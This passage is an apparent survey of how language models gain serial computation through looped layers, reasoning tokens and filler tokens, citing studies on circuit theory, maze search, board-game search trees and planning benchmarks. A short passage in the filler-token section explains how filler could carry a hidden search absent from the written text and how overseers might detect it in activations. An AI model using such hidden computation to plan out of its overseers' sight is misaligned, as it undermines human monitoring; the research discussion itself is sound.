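Looped language models are still mainly used in research. Chen and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts designs as widely used in leading models, but the looped models they discuss come from research papers. Most are small. Huginn and Ouro have about 3 billion weights, and the largest looped model that Huang and colleagues trained has 8 billion.

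Looping is commercially attractive mainly because it saves memory. Chen and colleagues used their formula to find the best design for a fixed training budget. With 3 gigabytes for the weights, the best design was a model that loops twice, while with 10 gigabytes it was a larger model with more experts and no looping. By this calculation, looping is most useful on phones and other small devices, and a developer with plenty of memory has less reason to use it. But the calculation is based only on loss, so it may understate the value of looping for reasoning.

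It is not publicly known whether the leading closed models loop any of their layers. Their developers generally do not publish the number of layers either, so outsiders cannot calculate how much serial computation such a model can do between one readable token and the next.

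## Reasoning tokens

A language model has the same number of layers for every problem, but it runs through all of them again for each token it writes. Reasoning tokens therefore add serial steps without adding weights, as looping through layers does, but they pass on their results as text that people can read.

### From the last layer back to the first

At the end of a forward pass, the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks one. The program turns this token into a list of numbers and feeds the list into the first layer, so the next pass starts with a result that took every layer to compute and can build on it. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so after 100 tokens a chain of computation can be 6,200 layers long.

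Each forward pass adds one token to the text that the next pass uses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of that token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers at each position. The model can also use the activations computed for earlier tokens, but these don't increase the number of sequential steps it can take. To continue an unfinished plan for more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write the plan out in tokens.

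### One token for each gate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved how much a model can gain from this. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to T:

$$\text{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \text{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

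The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, where n is the length of the input, T is any polynomial, and each gate is an AND, OR or NOT with at most two inputs. The right side is the set of problems that a fixed-depth transformer can solve with about T(n) written steps, a width that grows as log n, and a constant number of bits for each number it stores.

In the proof, the transformer works through the circuit one gate at a time. For each position in the text, it has a stored list of numbers that gives the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches the inputs, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as its next token. For example, if a circuit computes "B and not A", with A = 0 and B = 1, the model first writes 1 for "not A", then 1 for the answer. The circuit's depth doesn't matter,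 because each gate's inputs are already in the text when the model reaches that gate.

Without written steps, a transformer with the same limit on precision can solve only problems in AC0, the class of fixed-depth circuits that cannot count. This is still true if the number of reasoning tokens grows only as log n, because a fixed-depth circuit can try every possible transcript in parallel. Ten binary tokens, for instance, have only 1,024 possible transcripts.

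The theorem allows different weights for each input length, and its proof builds the circuit into the transformer in advance. It therefore shows that a suitable transformer exists for each problem, but not that training would find it or that one model could solve every such problem. Computing one gate per token is also slow for a wide, shallow circuit, but Li and colleagues prove that if the transformer's width can grow polynomially with input length, it can compute a whole AC0 circuit with each token.

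Their experiments with small transformers fit the theory. One task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. With written steps, even shallow networks did well, and a single layer was enough for another task, repeated squaring.

Much of the benefit of written steps must come from feeding the intermediate results back into the input, not only from giving the network more examples to learn from. Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back, and these networks did worse on all three of the serial tasks.

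### A written search of a maze

Suppose a prompt lists the connections 7–2, 5–9, 2–5, 7–4 and 2–8, and asks for a route from 7 to 9. A model could write:

7 4 7 2 8 2 5 9

1. From 7 it tries 4, which leads nowhere else, so it goes back to 7.
2. It tries 2, then 8, which is another dead end, so it goes back to 2.
3. It tries 5, which leads to 9.

For each token, the model only has to look up the connections of the current place and check which ones it has already tried. A much longer maze would need more tokens but no more layers, as long as the model could still find the right entries in the longer text. To write the direct route, 7 2 5 9, the model would have to choose the right branch at 7 and again at 2, which requires either look-ahead within a single forward pass or luck.

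### What a token count hides

The table compares three very different ways a 62-layer model can use 10,000 tokens. Filler tokens are text without useful content, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer.

| Use of 10,000 tokens | Longest chain of layer steps |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 620,000 |
| 100 separate chains of 100 tokens each | 6,200 |
| Filler, with the answer at the last position | 62 |

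All three take about 2N operations per token, plus the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. One cannot tell from the total number of tokens or operations which of the three a model used.

### One long chain or many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared one long chain of thought with many short ones on deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem with one chain of polynomial length, but that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing. The second result assumes that this kind of problem lies outside TC0, which is widely believed but unproved.

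Another of their examples shows why short chains fail. In a maze of ten forks in a row, each fork offers a path of 5 steps and one of 10, and both lead to the next fork. The shortest route takes 50 steps. A walker who picks paths at random always arrives within 100 steps, but arrives within 60 only by choosing the short path at least eight times, which happens about once in 18 attempts. With forty forks and a limit of 240 steps, the chance falls to about one in 11,000. One chain of 400 steps is certain to reach the end of this longer maze, while short attempts would typically need 11,000 tries, or 2.6 million steps.

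Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on such mazes and in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Over part of the range, making the chains slightly shorter meant running many more of them in parallel to compensate.

Parallel attempts work much better when each one has a fair chance and a checker can recognize success. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

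$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p = 0.1, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 65 per cent, but if p = 0.001 they raise it to only 1 per cent. Average accuracy can therefore mislead, as Roberts and colleagues point out. If p is 0.2 on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.1, but ten attempts at each problem solve only 45 per cent of them.

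In formal mathematics, a program can verify each proof. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model that skipped its usual reasoning and made several attempts proved 36.4 per cent of the theorems in one collection. With full reasoning and a single attempt, it proved 34.8 per cent and used almost four times as many tokens.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at, but no written results to build on. Early language models could not use them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler tokens than without them, although small transformers could learn to use them on certain tasks.

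Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models benefit from such additions to the prompt without special training. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. It solved 45 per cent, and 51 per cent when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, placeholder text and giving the question five times worked about as well.

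The next table shows results on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The filler was counting to 100, and the last column gives accuracy when the question appeared ten times.

| Model | Question only | With filler | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
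| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Repeating the question was more reliable than adding filler, which badly hurt Gemini 3 Pro's performance. More filler did not always help, as Opus 4.5 fell back to 55.5 per cent on arithmetic when the filler counted to 1,000. Greenblatt warns that both methods may help only with arithmetic, including arithmetic in word problems.

Extra positions provide only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems.

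*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal workings of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve chains of equations such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?". Adding filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 computed the chain at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers and the answer in the last ones. With 25 dots as filler, the same values appeared in the same layer order, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation over filler looks more like one ordinary forward pass spread over many positions than like a written derivation.

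They also copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, but only 6 per cent of the time to the answer of the problem they had copied from. The model therefore relies partly on what it computes at the dots.

Theory also suggests that filler adds width rather than depth. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Each blank token in their construction handles one combination of values, so 1,024 blank tokens could in principle check one route each in the ten-fork maze. To go beyond TC0, the transformer also has to repeat its layers. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that padding and repeated layers play the same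 roles under more realistic assumptions about precision.

Filler tokens could therefore support a wide, shallow search that does not appear in the text. An overseer with access to the activations might still detect such a search. On tasks with simple intermediate values, Brauer and colleagues recovered those values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases with the help of a language model.

### Whether a written search is internal

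Whether a model that writes out a search is searching internally depends on whether the transcript counts as part of the system. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search through a series of states, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the current state. A single forward pass cannot continue until it finds an answer, but a model that writes can, because the transcript stores the current state and the model reads it before each step.

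On this view, the model and its transcript form a single search system. The trained weights determine which candidates are generated, how they are evaluated and when the search stops. In AlphaZero, by contrast, programmers wrote the search procedure.

On the opposing view, the weights may contain no search. In the maze trace, the model applies one rule at every token, which is to go to an untried neighbour or go back if there is none. That rule is a learned heuristic, and the search exists only as a pattern in the text. People can read that text and stop the model if they dislike the plan, which they cannot do with a search in the activations. Written steps also leave opaque serial depth almost unchanged.

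Both descriptions are accurate. The first is more useful for judging how hard a problem a model can solve, and the second for judging how much it can plan without writing the plan out. Under either description, text that looks like a search is evidence of one only if the model uses it when choosing. To test this, researchers have to change the text and see whether the choice changes.

### Search trees from a board game

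Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, extracted search trees from models' reasoning about four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board. They chose it because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess. They ran a tournament among 27 models but could study only the 14 whose full reasoning was available, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces into search trees by listing every move and reply that the playing model had considered. They checked a sample against trees that people had drawn up.

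The average maximum depth of these trees ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. A ply is a single move by either player. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated that they looked four to six plies ahead, with better players looking further.

Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the analysis controlled for this, search depth made no measurable difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Because the weights were the same at both settings, this is good evidence that searching more helps.

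The deeper parts of the trees had little to do with the moves the models chose. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move with two formulas. One scored the positions at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming each player picks the best move. The other scored only the position right after each first move. The second formula predicted better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

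They then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again:

- Deleting the final conclusion changed the move at most 2.1 per cent of the time.
- Deleting the conclusion and all discussion of the chosen move changed it 32 to 60 per cent of the time.
- Putting back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences brought this down to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent.
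- Putting back the deeper look-ahead as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The models therefore perform a simple search in their written reasoning. They list several moves, judge each one and choose, and what they write affects the choice. But they judge each move almost entirely by the position immediately after it.

The comparison with people is less certain. The earlier study inferred people's search depth by fitting a formula to their moves, while the depth for models comes from what they wrote. A model might also look ahead in its activations without writing it down. In chess, the much smaller Leela network shows signs of looking seven half-moves ahead in a single pass. The study of models also covers only one game and leaves out the reasoning of the strongest closed models.

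### Judging steps and judging what is reachable

Planning also involves more than one skill. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on the 1,040 questions of ACPBench-Hard. Some of the benchmark's eight kinds of question concern single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others ask what can ever be reached, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or with files for recording the states they had explored.

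The researchers then asked how many separate abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from a formula with two, in which the chance of a correct answer is

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ turns any number into a probability. The two probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 per cent chance on the first part and a 20 per cent chance on the second succeeds 18 per cent of the time.

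The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, mainly affects questions about single steps. The second, structural enumeration, mainly affects questions about what is reachable. In the Qwen3.5 models, the fitted effect of size (on a logarithmic scale) was 4.34 for the first ability and 0.07 for the second. Written reasoning raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. The files did not help with the second ability either.

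One experiment suggests that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model can use the results of a search much better than it can produce them. On questions about which facts can come true, it scored 56.9 per cent with ordinary written reasoning and 70.0 per cent when given a complete and correct list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35.4 per cent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

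On the hardest kind of question, about actions that can never become possible, models were about 3 per cent accurate when they had to produce an answer and 63 per cent accurate when they only had to say yes or no. Guessing gives 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

The study's main limitation is that it tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters. The researchers did not test leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and they accept that larger models or other kinds of training might produce the missing ability.

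### Planning in stronger models

Results from larger models give good reason to doubt that these failures reflect limits on language models in general. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly created problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The models received formal descriptions of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and had to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the table includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program that was a winner of the competition and had 30 minutes per problem. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all meaningful names.

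| System | Problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning tokens for the disguised problems, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 to its training in reasoning.

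A long plan does not always require a long search, though. For problems about stacking blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch, a heuristic that works for any number of blocks. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the search program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Scorpion Maidu runs on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialized chips.

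Even these results understate the frontier at the end of 2026, because stronger models have appeared since. AI produced the proof of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic released in November, and a proof of that kind takes a very long chain of reasoning. We can't tell from the proof how many alternatives the system compared, and models that strong haven't been tested on four-in-a-row or ACPBench-Hard.

### Thinking time

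Reasoning tokens correspond to an animal's thinking time rather than its brain size, because the number used varies from problem to problem within a single model. Similarly, a raven can take longer over a hard problem than an easy one, though it has the same neurons for both.

The length of a model's reasoning also correlates with human response times on tasks other than abductive reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles, that found correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested judgements about invented words and found no general correspondence, although one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did use more tokens on the words that took people longer.

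*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that the depth of processing behind each token might measure effort better than the number of tokens. Two models can write equally long answers while one does much more work per token.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that the benefit of extra tokens shrinks as the budget grows, and that models that reason at length sometimes abandon a correct answer. The best reasoning length depended on the problem's difficulty. An animal that deliberates too long may lose its meal, so it has a reason to stop. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models face no such pressure, and that this is partly why they write look-ahead they never use.

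### Exchanging parameters for tokens

A model with 5 billion parameters can write 14 tokens with roughly the computation a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write one. Whether the 14 tokens are more useful depends on the problem. *Exstill* (2026) summarizes the best-known early result, from Snell and colleagues in 2024, as showing that well-used computation at answer time let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already partly solve.

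Reasoning has since become a standard feature of small models, and users can often choose how much to use. *Exstill* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off. Both scores come from the same weights, so the comparison shows how much reasoning tokens help a small model but not how many parameters they replace.

Roberts and colleagues came closer to measuring the trade-off between model size and inference-time computation by comparing small models given several attempts with larger models under the same budget. The small models had an advantage, which they kept after further training on example answers, but even the larger models in the study were small by current standards.

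Larger models may also make better use of each token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a stronger model can propose better and more varied candidates and judge them more accurately. Small models with more computation should therefore do best where answers are easy to check, and larger models where answers are hard to check. There is also no single trade-off rate like the one Jones found for Hex. Like loops, extra tokens help more with calculation than with missing facts, although a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others.
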